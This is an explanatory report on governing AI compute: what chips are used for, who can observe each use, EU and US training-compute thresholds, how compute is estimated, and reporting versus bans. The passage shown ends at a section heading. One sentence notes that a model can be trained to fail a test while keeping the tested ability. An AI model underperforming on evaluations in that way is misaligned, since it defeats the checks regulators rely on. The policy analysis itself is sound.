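# Which uses of AI compute to monitor and limit

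## What AI compute is used for and who can see each use

Compute is the computing power that developers use to build and run artificial intelligence (AI) models. It comes from specialised chips, which companies link together in data centres by the tens of thousands for the largest jobs, and it accounts for a large part of a leading AI company's spending. Governments have begun to use compute to regulate AI, an approach called compute governance. In October 2022 the United States barred sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. A year later President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report their largest training runs, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The European Union's AI Act also classifies some models by the compute used to train them.

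A government that takes this route has to choose whether to target individual training runs, the total compute a company uses to develop models, data centres and chips, or inference, which means running a trained model to produce outputs. It also has to decide whether to monitor or to limit. Monitoring means finding out who is using compute, how much of it and for what. Limiting means preventing some of that use or capping its amount. So far the rules for developers have mostly concerned training. *Beyond Training* (2026), a classification of possible ways to govern inference, describes present practice as "a governance of training" because the thresholds apply to the cumulative compute behind a model.

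### Why regulators turned to compute

The standard argument comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which starts from the three technical inputs to an AI system: data, algorithms and compute. Once someone has published a dataset or an algorithm, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. A chip, by contrast, is a physical object that only one company can use at a time.

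Sastry and colleagues identify four properties that make compute practical to govern. It is detectable, because a large AI cluster fills an industrial building and needs its own cooling and power infrastructure. It is excludable, because whoever holds a chip can keep others from using it, most crudely by unplugging it. It is quantifiable, because chips can be counted and have published speeds, whereas nobody has a good unit for a research team's talent. Its supply chain is also concentrated. When they wrote, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, made the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build, and Nvidia had over 90% of the market for data-centre graphics processors. A regulator therefore has only a few firms to deal with at several points in the chain.

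The argument also depends on compute being important to AI. Sastry and colleagues base this on the observation that models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and that models with more users need more compute to serve them. How far the link between training compute and capability still holds is disputed. Another weakness is that the four properties describe hardware and apply only partly to the calculations it performs. For example, Sastry and colleagues concede that finding a data centre does not identify the models inside it.

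### Six uses of a chip-hour

A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour. A frontier company, which builds the most capable general-purpose models, can use a chip-hour in any of six ways, and it is hard to tell which from the building. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing resources, notes that the data centres in its database may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models.

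Researchers usually experiment first, training many small or partial models to learn which designs and data are worth using in a larger run. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) also includes in this category the generation of synthetic data (text that one model writes for another to learn from) and the training of models that a company never releases. Experiment compute is the part of this category used for trial runs and research, not for a released model's final run. Its share is large, since most research and development spending on compute at the three companies that Denain and Wu examined went to something other than final runs.

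Pretraining is the long first stage of the final run. The model processes a vast body of data, split into tokens (words or fragments of words), and predicts each token from those before it. After each batch, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. The chips have to stay synchronized and exchange results constantly, so developers have kept them close together.

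Post-training then makes the pretrained model useful. Much of it today is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task many times, a scoring procedure grades the attempts, and the software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Because producing the attempts is inference, Denain and Wu assume that chips run at a lower share of their peak speed in reinforcement learning than in pretraining. Pretraining and post-training together make up the training run.

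Evaluation means testing the model's ability or safety, during training or after it. It doesn't change the model's parameters, so computationally it is also inference. Internal deployment is the developer's use of its own model, often before any release. Staff and automated agents use the model to write code, produce training data or carry out research. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, part of a published scenario of rapid AI progress, projected that by 2027 the leading company would devote 35% of its compute to research experiments, 20% to synthetic data and 5–10% to running AI systems that do research. These figures are guesses about a future company, but they show how large internal uses could become. The last use is inference for customers, who send requests through a chatbot or a programming interface.

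The six purposes involve only two kinds of calculation, updating a model's parameters and running the model. Experiments and post-training mix the two, while evaluation, internal deployment and serving customers only run the model. An observer who could always tell whether a chip was running a model would still not know whether it was doing so for a paying customer, a safety tester or an automated researcher.

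The term "training compute" also causes confusion. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* uses it to mean only the final run. By that definition, OpenAI's GPT-5 used less than GPT-4.5, but its total was probably higher if experiments are included. Development compute is a wider measure that covers final runs, experiments, data generation and internal research agents.

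Estimates of how compute is split between building models and serving them depend on whose compute is counted. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI divided its compute roughly evenly between research and development and inference in 2025, after using more for research and development in 2024. In older industry figures collected by Sastry and colleagues, inference made up 60% of Google's machine-learning energy use in 2019–2021 and about 90% of the workload at Amazon's cloud business. These figures cover search, translation and voice recognition for billions of people, so they are a poor guide to a company whose main business is developing frontier models.

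### How much calculation each use takes

Two approximations cover most of what a regulator needs. Villalobos and Atkinson (2023), in *Trading off compute in training and inference*, state them in terms of N, the number of parameters, and D, the number of training tokens:

training compute ≈ 6 × N × D

inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, because each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition. Training takes about 6 because it adds a second pass in reverse, which calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error and takes about 4 FLOP per parameter for each token.

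Take a model with 200 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. ("Active" matters because in many recent models, known as mixtures of experts, each token passes through only some of the parameters, and N counts only those.) Training takes

6 × (2 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

Running the model takes 2 × (2 × 10¹¹) = 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token. A thousand-token answer therefore takes 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and matching the training run would take 45 billion such answers, or 45 trillion tokens. A company that serves a trillion tokens a day would reach that total in 45 days. At 100 billion tokens a day, it would take 450 days. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training* gives 100 billion a day as an early figure for OpenAI, citing its chief executive, Sam Altman.

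The size of the model has no bearing on the break-even point. If T is the number of tokens served, serving has used as much compute as training when

2 × N × T = 6 × N × D.

N cancels, leaving T = 3D. Whatever its size, a model has used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed three times its training tokens.

These are rough estimates. They leave out the extra computation needed to relate distant parts of a long text, and the training formula fits reinforcement learning poorly because the model may generate far more tokens than it learns from. They also count calculations, while companies pay for chip time, and inference tends to leave more of a chip's capacity idle than training does. If chip utilisation were half as high in inference as in training, the model above would have used as many chip-hours for inference as for training after serving 22.5 trillion tokens.

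### Calculations, speed and chips

Rules on compute count different things, which are easy to confuse. FLOP measures the total calculation a job has done, FLOP per second measures the speed of calculation, and the number of chips measures the amount of hardware. Because chips differ in speed, analysts often convert chip counts into H100-equivalents, named after a widely used Nvidia chip. Epoch AI's *Methodology* does this by dividing the total peak speed of a site's chips by 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, the H100's peak speed at 8-bit precision.

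Executive Order 14110 required reporting on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (a quantity) and, separately, on computing clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second (a rate). An international chip registry, which Sastry and colleagues discuss, would record the stock of chips.

The conversions between them depend on time and utilisation. A cluster at the order's limit amounts to about 50,000 H100-equivalents. At peak speed, it would perform 10²⁶ operations in a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days. At a third of that speed, it would need about 35 days, and the 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the example above would take a little over six. A cluster's specifications therefore show which training runs it could have carried out in a given period, though not which runs took place. Sastry and colleagues suggest using hardware records to check what developers report against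 what their clusters could have done.

The gap is wider at the scale of a whole company. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 (90% confidence interval: 1.25 to 2.19 million). At a third of peak speed, that many chips perform about 10²⁶ operations a day. OpenAI could therefore have passed the order's figure every day across all its work without any single training run coming near it. A rule that counts FLOP has to define which calculations belong to the same job, and developers have some freedom in how they draw that line. Counting chips instead avoids this problem, but it treats a chatbot for schools and a frontier training run alike.

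### Who can see what

A regulator can ask the developer what it uses its chips for. The table shows what others could find out if the developer declined to answer.

| Observer | What it can see | Uses it can identify | What stays invisible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip seller | Buyer, type and number of chips at the time of sale | None | Later resale or rental; all uses |
| Cloud provider | Customer's identity, chips and hours, power draw, traffic between machines | Probably large-scale pretraining and large-scale inference | Code, data, purpose of a job |
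| Grid operator | A site's total electrical load and its swings | Possibly a very large training run | Who rents the chips; smaller jobs |
| Satellite analyst | Buildings, cooling equipment, generators, substations, heat | None | Who rents the chips; all uses |
| Customer | Its own requests, outputs and bill | Its own inference | Other customers' volume; training; all internal uses |

Chip sellers know who buys their chips, but the buyer is often not the user. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on, according to Epoch AI, and rent most of it from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Nvidia's order book would show those companies as the buyers.

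Cloud providers know far more. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024), which drew on interviews with commercial providers and on their privacy policies, sorts their records by how easily a customer could falsify them. Names, addresses and payment details can be spoofed. Billing records, which show the hardware a customer requested and the hours it ran, are very hard to fake. Providers also log power consumption and network traffic to keep their services running, and a customer would probably have to slow a job down to disguise it in those logs. Providers deliberately avoid access to code, data and training settings, because customers would not rent the machines otherwise. The paper concludes that providers could likely recognise large pretraining and inference jobs from the data they already collect. However, *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025)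 still lists the classification and verification of workloads as unsolved.

The cloud provider that knows most about a developer's compute use may belong to the same corporate group or to a competitor, so it isn't always an outside observer. Google DeepMind and Meta's frontier laboratory are part of parent companies that own the chips. SpaceXAI belongs to a group that rents part of its capacity to two competitors, Anthropic and Google. *Governing Through the Cloud* proposes that providers should have the same duties when they supply compute internally as when they supply it to customers. This would close the legal gap but would not make the records independent.

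Grid operators see large training runs as a nuisance because they cause sudden swings in demand. When one phase of training ends and the chips pause to combine results, a large data centre's demand may drop by 300 megawatts in moments and then jump back, according to E&E News' *AI power demand creates ‘high likelihood, high impact’ grid risks*. In the same article, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which oversees grid reliability, says that data centres typically neither warn grid operators of these swings nor share the technical data that would explain them. The swings could in principle help to detect training, since *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) found in simulation that a meter on the whole facility can reveal large training runs. But few utilities are set up to look for them. NERC found that many of the organisations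 it surveyed had no specific procedures for such loads, according to E&E News' *AI boom sparks rare warning of ‘significant risks’ to grid*.

More data on electricity may be coming, though most of it depends on the cooperation of data centre operators. NERC's 2026 alert on large loads came with a questionnaire for data centres, which MRO's *Large loads continue to reshape power grid planning and operations* describes as a way to give the industry better visibility. In March 2026 the US Energy Information Administration opened a voluntary pilot survey of data centre energy use. It had identified 196 companies in three regions and would ask each about at least one site (EIA, 2026). The agency has told senators that it plans to follow the pilot with a mandatory survey, according to Senator Warren's office (2026). These surveys are mainly about energy, so even complete answers would show how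 much power each site draws but not what its chips compute.

Satellite images reveal a lot about a data centre's building, but not what happens inside it. Analysts at Epoch AI recognise AI data centres by their cooling units, rows of backup generators and substations, then estimate power from the number and size of the fans. For one building at a Google site in Omaha, this method gave 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity in a permit document. Thermal images can show that a site is running, as *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* reported of a bitcoin-mining centre in Texas. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a range from 30% to 79%, so more than half may be missing. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 megawatts of computing equipment and the equivalent of 199,000 H100s, but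 marks its identification of Google DeepMind as the user "speculative".

Customers see the least. Companies charge by the token partly to reflect the compute used for each answer, but a bill does not show the size of the model or how many other people are using it.

Almost no one outside the developer can see the remaining uses, which are experiments, evaluation and internal deployment. If the developer rents its chips, the provider can see that they are busy but has no record of what they are used for. Some inference is also hidden. Running one copy of a model takes far fewer chips than training it, perhaps a few dozen, so if someone steals the parameters or the developer publishes them, copies can run on hardware that nobody is monitoring. Sastry and colleagues think it would be very difficult to find every deployment of a given model, which is one of their main reasons for regulating development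 as well.

### Monitoring and limiting

The party that can best observe a use of compute often cannot stop it. A satellite analyst can find a data centre but has no power over it, and a chip seller can refuse an order but learns little after delivery. Cloud providers come closest to doing both, but their control is imprecise. *Governing Through the Cloud* rates suspending a customer's account as highly feasible, but finds that providers cannot block a particular model without looking at the customer's code or data. To halt one forbidden training run, a provider might also have to cut off the experiments and paying users on the same account.

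Limiting a use also requires earlier and more accurate evidence than monitoring it. Records can help investigators trace who trained or ran a harmful system months later, but a limit has to take effect before or during the job, so someone must recognise the job by then. Errors also do more harm when they trigger a limit. *Governing Through the Cloud* reviews workload classifiers that reached about 95% accuracy on research data, and warns that a 5% error rate may be too high even for reporting customers to a regulator. The tolerable rate would be lower still if the penalty were an immediate shutdown.

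The difficulty is greatest for limits that apply to one use of compute and exempt another. A cap on training alone, for instance, works only if someone can tell training from inference. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this distinction may become unreliable as the two become more alike. A cap on chips doesn't depend on the distinction and restricts all six uses together.

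## The case for regulating the training run

A training compute threshold is a number of FLOP above which a model or its developer falls under a rule. The European Union has one, the United States had one for about fifteen months, and California and New York have since put one into state law. Two papers make the fullest case for these thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024) wrote *Training Compute Thresholds* for regulators in general, while Pistillo and colleagues wrote *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* mainly for American lawyers. The papers list nearly the same advantages, and both recommend that regulators use the threshold for the modest purpose of picking out models that someone should examine more closely.

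### Why count training compute

The most important claimed advantage, which Heim and Koessler themselves call the most controversial, is that training compute tracks what a model can do. Researchers have found that more training compute lowers a model's loss, the error in its predictions, in regular patterns called scaling laws. Models with lower loss tend to do better at practical tasks. More capable models are more dangerous if they are misused or if they pursue goals their developers never intended. More people also rely on them, so their failures do more harm.

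Each of these links is imprecise. Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but abilities can appear suddenly. In an example from Pistillo and colleagues, early versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero on an arithmetic test until training reached about 2 × 10²² FLOP, when performance jumped. Risk also depends on things outside the model, such as how many people want to do harm with it and how well institutions cope with attacks. Heim and Koessler therefore call training compute "a very crude proxy" for risk. Pistillo and colleagues see the sudden jumps as a reason to have a threshold, because if nobody can predict which dangerous ability a larger run will produce, it makes sense to scrutinize the largest runs most closely.

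A company can also estimate a large run's compute before the run starts, because it reserves the chips and money months ahead. By contrast, nobody can test a model's abilities before the model exists. An early estimate lets the developer take precautions during training, such as guarding the model's parameters against theft.

A company can also estimate the compute used in a training run with a little arithmetic on figures it already has. Test scores are harder to compare because they change with the wording of a question, rise if the test has leaked into the training data, and can come from different tests of the same ability.

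Developers also have trouble evading a compute threshold. A company can train a model to fail a particular test while keeping the ability being tested, but cutting compute makes the model worse if the training methods stay the same. Pistillo and colleagues still expect some companies to manipulate how their compute is counted. They mention proposals to monitor compute use below the threshold as well, to catch companies that split up a run or outsource part of it.

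Outsiders can partly check the figure. Cloud providers already bill by the chip-hour, and anyone can convert chip-hours into approximate FLOP without seeing the customer's code or data. This works best when the law counts one large, continuous job. If the law also counts smaller jobs that fed into the model, the provider's records are less useful, because they show how long the chips ran but not which model each job contributed to.

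Finally, a compute threshold spares small developers. Heim and Koessler put the cost of 10²⁵ operations at about $7 million and of 10²⁶ at about $70 million, so a threshold at either level leaves out most universities and start-ups. These figures assume a rental price of $1.80 an hour for an H100 chip, which they describe as rather optimistic, and exclude staff and experiments. The protection weakens as computing gets cheaper. They cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys in AI chips doubles every 2.1 years, so 10²⁵ operations that cost $7 million in 2024 would cost about half as much in 2026.

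### A filter for closer scrutiny

Heim and Koessler argue that a crude measure of risk should trigger light duties that regulators can later withdraw, while a better measure can support more burdensome and permanent ones. In their scheme, regulators use compute to identify the models that might be dangerous. The developer then tests those models and assesses their risks, and the results determine which safeguards it must adopt. Some precautions, such as strong security for the model's parameters, can start at the compute threshold, provided the developer may drop them if the tests find nothing worrying.

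Other fields also use simple thresholds to decide what to examine more closely. The US Environmental Protection Agency first checks whether a contaminant exceeds a set concentration, and carries out a full ecological risk assessment only if it does. The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union to assess their systemic risks. The number of users doesn't measure harm, so a platform just above the threshold may be harmless. Pistillo and colleagues similarly describe the compute threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

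Regulators need some filter because they have few staff. The EU's evaluation unit for AI models had 36 people just before the Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Pistillo and colleagues report that the number of models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP grew from two in 2017 to over 200 by the time they wrote. A unit of 36 could not examine each of these in depth.

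The filter misses dangerous models that need little compute. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took very little compute to train compared with frontier language models. When researchers reversed the goal of MegaSyn, a drug-discovery tool, to search for toxic molecules, it found tens of thousands of candidates in under six hours, including known chemical agents. A lower threshold for biology might help, but Heim and Koessler are unsure. Specialised biological tools need about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models, so a threshold low enough to include them would also include a great many research groups. A compute filter is also poorly suited to harms such as discrimination in hiring or breach of copyright, which models of any size can cause. Heim and Koessler think that most AI rules should not depend on training compute.

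### The rules compared

The table lists the main thresholds as of the end of 2026. An "operation" in the American rules may be an integer or a floating-point operation, but the difference does not currently matter in practice.

| Rule | What it counts | Who must act | When they must act | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP, including synthetic data and post-training | Company that places the model on the EU market | Within two weeks of passing the figure or learning that the model will pass it | In force; fines possible since August 2026 |
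| US Executive Order 14110 | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Company developing or planning such a model | During planning and development | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Company that has trained or begun to train such a model, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Public report by the time of release | In force since January 2026 |
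| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Mainly companies with over $500 million in annual revenue | Report of a safety incident within 72 hours | Takes effect in January 2027 |

The executive order mostly required companies to tell the government about the models they were training or planning, how they protected the parameters, and what they had found in red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to put this into practice, but the order ended before the reporting system was running.

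The EU's threshold is ten times lower than the American ones and has more consequences. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm that the most capable models could cause. The model's provider has to notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine their providers since 2 August 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply, according to Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation*.

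Enforcement began soon after the Commission gained its powers, when its AI Office sent model providers their first formal requests for information in late August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. One set of requests, sent to developers of some of the most advanced models, asked about security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release.

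The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set out how the Commission interprets the threshold. They don't bind companies, but the Commission will base its enforcement of the Act on them. A provider should estimate the model's total compute before the large pretraining run begins. If the estimate exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, the provider has two weeks to notify the Commission, giving the estimate to two significant digits and explaining the method used. If the estimate is lower, the provider has to keep counting compute for as long as it develops the model.

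Providers can challenge the presumption, which makes the EU threshold a filter in Heim and Koessler's sense. A provider can use test results, or forecasts of them, to argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones. But it bears the burden of proof and has to meet all the duties while the Commission decides. It can't argue that its safeguards have made the model safe, because the Commission treats safeguards as part of complying with the duties, not as grounds for exemption.

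The EU and the executive order also differ in how they treat models that stay inside a company. The order covered development itself. The EU's duties apply to companies that place a model on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on the market. The Commission does treat some internal use as placing a model on the market, for example when a company relies on the model for processes essential to a service it sells. A model that only helps its developer do AI research might well not count as placed on the market.

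### What the EU counts

The AI Act refers to the "cumulative" compute used for training. As a general rule, the European Commission says providers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities. This includes pretraining and any post-training that changes the parameters. It also includes compute used to generate synthetic data with another model, unless the data is publicly accessible. A developer that generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten has to count the compute used to generate all 100. A developer that merges existing models, or starts from the parameters of an old one, also has to add the compute used to train them.

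The exclusions are just as important:

- Evaluations and red-teaming, since they do not improve the model.
- Research whose only product is what people learned from it, including failed experiments.
- The training of a larger "parent" model in distillation, where a developer trains one model on the outputs of another.
- The training of auxiliary models, such as the reward models that grade attempts in reinforcement learning.
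- Calculations that chips repeat in order to save memory.

The Commission wants to measure the compute that made a particular model capable, so it does not count compute that contributed only by teaching the model's developers something. This excludes much of a company's development compute.

Heim and Koessler recommend counting only pretraining compute, for three reasons. First, research on scaling laws relates performance to pretraining compute, and no similar evidence supports a broader total. Second, fine-tuning added little compute when they wrote, usually about 1% of the pretraining amount and 14% in the largest ordinary case they knew of. Third, developers fine-tune the same model many times, and each round would require a recount. The second reason is now the weakest, because developers have since made much heavier use of reinforcement learning. The other two still have some force,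 and a count limited to pretraining would also be the easiest for a cloud provider to confirm.

A hypothetical example shows how much depends on the definition. A company trains a model with 100 billion active parameters on 14 trillion tokens, including 500 billion generated by a larger model with 400 billion active parameters. The larger model generated 2 trillion tokens in total, and the company discarded the rest. The company then uses reinforcement learning, in which the smaller model generates 2 trillion tokens of attempts and learns from 1 trillion of them. As before, running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training takes about 6.

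| Item | Calculation | FLOP | Does the Commission count it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 6 × 10¹¹ × (1.4 × 10¹³) | 8.4 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Reinforcement learning | 2 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹²) + 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹² | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Writing the synthetic data | 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (2 × 10¹²) | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | Yes |
| Training the larger model on 15 trillion tokens | 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | No |

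Heim and Koessler's method gives a total of 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the model, which is below the EU threshold, while the Commission's method gives 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above it. The total would have been 9.8 × 10²⁴, also below the threshold, if the Commission had counted only the synthetic text that the company kept. The company could also get below the threshold by putting all the synthetic text online, which would reduce the total to 9.4 × 10²⁴ without changing the model. None of these totals includes the largest item in the table, the training of the larger model, although that training may account for much of the new model's ability. The larger model would be subject to the rules in its own right if the company put it on the EU market.

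A different rule applies when one company modifies another's model. The Commission considers the modifier to be the provider of a new model if the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original. For an original trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, that means more than 10²⁵ FLOP. If the modifier neither knows nor can estimate the original figure, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with systemic risk. A company that exceeds the applicable amount when modifying a model with systemic risk also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

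The Commission used a fraction because a larger model takes more compute to learn the same amount of new data, so a fixed number would have fallen hardest on companies that modify large models. The Commission admits that few modifications currently reach a third. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) questions whether the fraction captures the changes that matter, because the law firm behind it has seen institutions substantially alter a model's capabilities with far less compute and fairly small datasets. Someone who modifies a model could therefore make it considerably more dangerous without becoming its provider. The original developer would still have duties but may not know about the change.

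### Measuring a run

The European Commission accepts any sensible method of estimating training compute and describes two. The first starts from the design of the model. For an ordinary large language model, in which every parameter handles every token, it multiplies 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens. In one of the Commission's examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens uses 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. The calculation takes a minute and needs no records from the data centre. It overestimates compute if someone counts all the parameters of a mixture-of-experts model instead of only those active for each token. A model with a trillion parameters, 100 billion of them active, would appear to have used ten times as much compute as it did.

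The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute = number of chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that the job achieved. Suppose the company in the example above pretrained its model on 8,000 H100s for 31 days. In the Commission's example, an H100 has a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second. The chips would have performed about 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations at full speed and about 8.5 × 10²⁴ at 40% utilisation, which roughly matches the first method's result.

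Utilisation is the weak point of the estimate because, unlike the number of chips and the hours they ran, it does not appear on a bill. An outsider who assumed 50% instead of 40% would get 1.06 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold, and one who assumed 30% would get 6.4 × 10²⁴. Numerical precision can also cause errors, because an H100's peak speed doubles when it moves from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. The Commission counts every operation equally whatever its precision, so an estimate that uses the 8-bit peak speed for a 16-bit job is twice as high as it should be.

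The two methods are best used together. The developer knows the size of the model and the data, the cloud provider knows the chips and the hours, and a large gap between their results would give a regulator reason to ask questions. Neither method is precise enough to settle a close case. The Commission allows an error of 30% either way, partly because providers must make their estimates before training ends. With that margin, any reported figure between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP could belong to a model on either side of the threshold.

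A 30% error in measuring training compute is tolerable for a filter. Leading developers' training compute was growing about fourfold a year when Heim and Koessler wrote, so an error of that size amounted to a couple of months of growth, and they argued that the exact method of measurement was not critical. Pistillo and colleagues worry more about the lack of an industry standard for measuring and reporting compute. A standard would at least stop two companies from reporting different figures for identical training runs.

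### Reporting a run and forbidding one

The same number could serve as a ceiling. Pistillo and colleagues describe proposals with several tiers, in which the lowest brings light duties and training above the highest is banned. Some make exceptions, such as for an international consortium or runs with strong evidence of safety. A US bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, would have stopped short of a ban. It would have required developers of smaller models to register and run benchmark tests, and developers of the largest to get a permit before training.

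Requiring a report takes much weaker evidence than imposing a ban. If a harmless model crosses a reporting threshold, the company fills in forms and runs tests, whereas a ceiling would deprive the company of the model and the public of any benefits. Nobody would learn that the model was harmless, because the tests that could show this require a trained model. The EU's right to challenge the presumption would be of little use under a ban, because a company could offer only forecasts of what its model would be able to do, and Heim and Koessler consider such forecasts highly unreliable.

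A ceiling on cumulative compute can also take effect at an awkward moment. In the example above, the model has used exactly 10²⁵ FLOP when pretraining ends, counting the synthetic data, and exceeds the ceiling as soon as reinforcement learning begins. A reporting rule can handle this with a late notification. A ban would halt the project at the start of post-training, when developers usually teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The developer could plan around this only if it could predict its final total with an error well below 30%.

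A ban would also give companies a much stronger reason than a reporting rule to keep their counted compute low. Many would redesign a project to save a model from a ban, though few would do so to avoid a notification. The EU's exclusions offer several ways to do it: a company could publish its synthetic data, put more of the compute into a parent model, or use it for experiments that make the final run more efficient. A ceiling would therefore need a tighter definition of training compute than a reporting rule does, and someone other than the developer would need to do the counting.

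The argument for still having a ceiling is that some harms could occur before test results are available. Heim and Koessler say that models larger than any yet trained may have dangerous abilities that are hard to predict. If the harm might be irreversible, a government could reasonably accept the loss of some harmless models. It could also set the ceiling low to allow for the crudeness of the measure. One proposed treaty would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's reporting figure. Heim and Koessler, by contrast, hold that stricter duties should come with a higher threshold, other things being equal, and in 2024 they called it very cautious to apply even ordinary oversight to models between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP. A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would forbid models of a size that companies have already released, so its defenders have to argue for holding back the whole field and can't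 rely on each forbidden model being dangerous.

### Keeping the number current

Critics object that a fixed compute threshold goes out of date quickly, as the researcher Sara Hooker argued in 2024. At fourfold growth a year, the largest training runs become ten times larger in about twenty months. Bertuzzi reported in April 2026, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably pass the EU's threshold within months. A threshold that catches so many models no longer saves a small office much work.

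It is less obvious whether the threshold should rise or fall. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower it. But they also let more small companies reach any given capability, and a lower threshold would burden those companies and the regulator. Cheaper chips put more companies above the threshold without making a training run of a given size any more dangerous. Experience may show that models of a certain size are safe, or society may get better at defending itself, and either would justify a higher threshold. Heim and Koessler expect a threshold that began as a precaution to rise as understanding improves.

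Both papers reply to the objection by asking for regular revision of the threshold. A law can fix a number and let a regulator change it, as the AI Act and the executive order did, or it can tie the threshold to the largest known run, for example at a tenth of its compute. The second kind of threshold updates without a vote, but it would release older models from oversight whenever a larger one appeared, even if they were still as dangerous. Heim and Koessler suggest that officials review the number at least every couple of months. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey of US federal agencies, which were more likely to review their rules when they had a clear interval for it. California's SB 53 sets a yearly interval for the state's Department of Technology to make recommendations on the law's definitions.

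The EU's record so far is not encouraging. The Commission can change the figure without a new law, and a review was among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). But Bertuzzi reported that in April the Commission had still not committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one. Companies want to know in advance which rules will apply to them, and each revision makes that less certain.

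The right to challenge the presumption partly makes up for the delay. The European Commission judges "high-impact capabilities" by comparing a model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, and it considers how far the model exceeds the threshold. A company whose model is slightly above 10²⁵ FLOP should therefore find it easier to win an exemption as the leading models grow. But the Commission has to examine each case separately, so when the threshold is outdated, the right to challenge helps companies more than it helps the Commission's staff.

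Lawmakers can also combine compute with other criteria. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the compute cost over $100 million. At Heim and Koessler's prices, a run would have needed about 1.4 × 10²⁶ operations to cost that much, and that number would have risen as chips became cheaper. The cost test would have kept exempting small developers without being amended, but it would not have accounted for algorithms that achieve more with the same compute.

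The AI Act deals with that problem by letting the Commission designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP as posing systemic risk if its capabilities or impact match those of models above that threshold. The Commission considers factors such as the model's size, its training data and whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Pistillo and colleagues add that models with openly published parameters may warrant a lower threshold for some duties, because others can train them further and nobody can recall them. But user numbers and test results are available only once a model exists, so a rule based on them alone would not give regulators the early notice that makes training compute attractive.

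## The case for limiting a company's total development compute

Current legal thresholds apply to the compute used for each model separately. A company can obey them all and still use most of its chips for research to improve its next model. Some researchers therefore want governments to limit a company's total development compute, including experiments and internal research.

### How small the final run is

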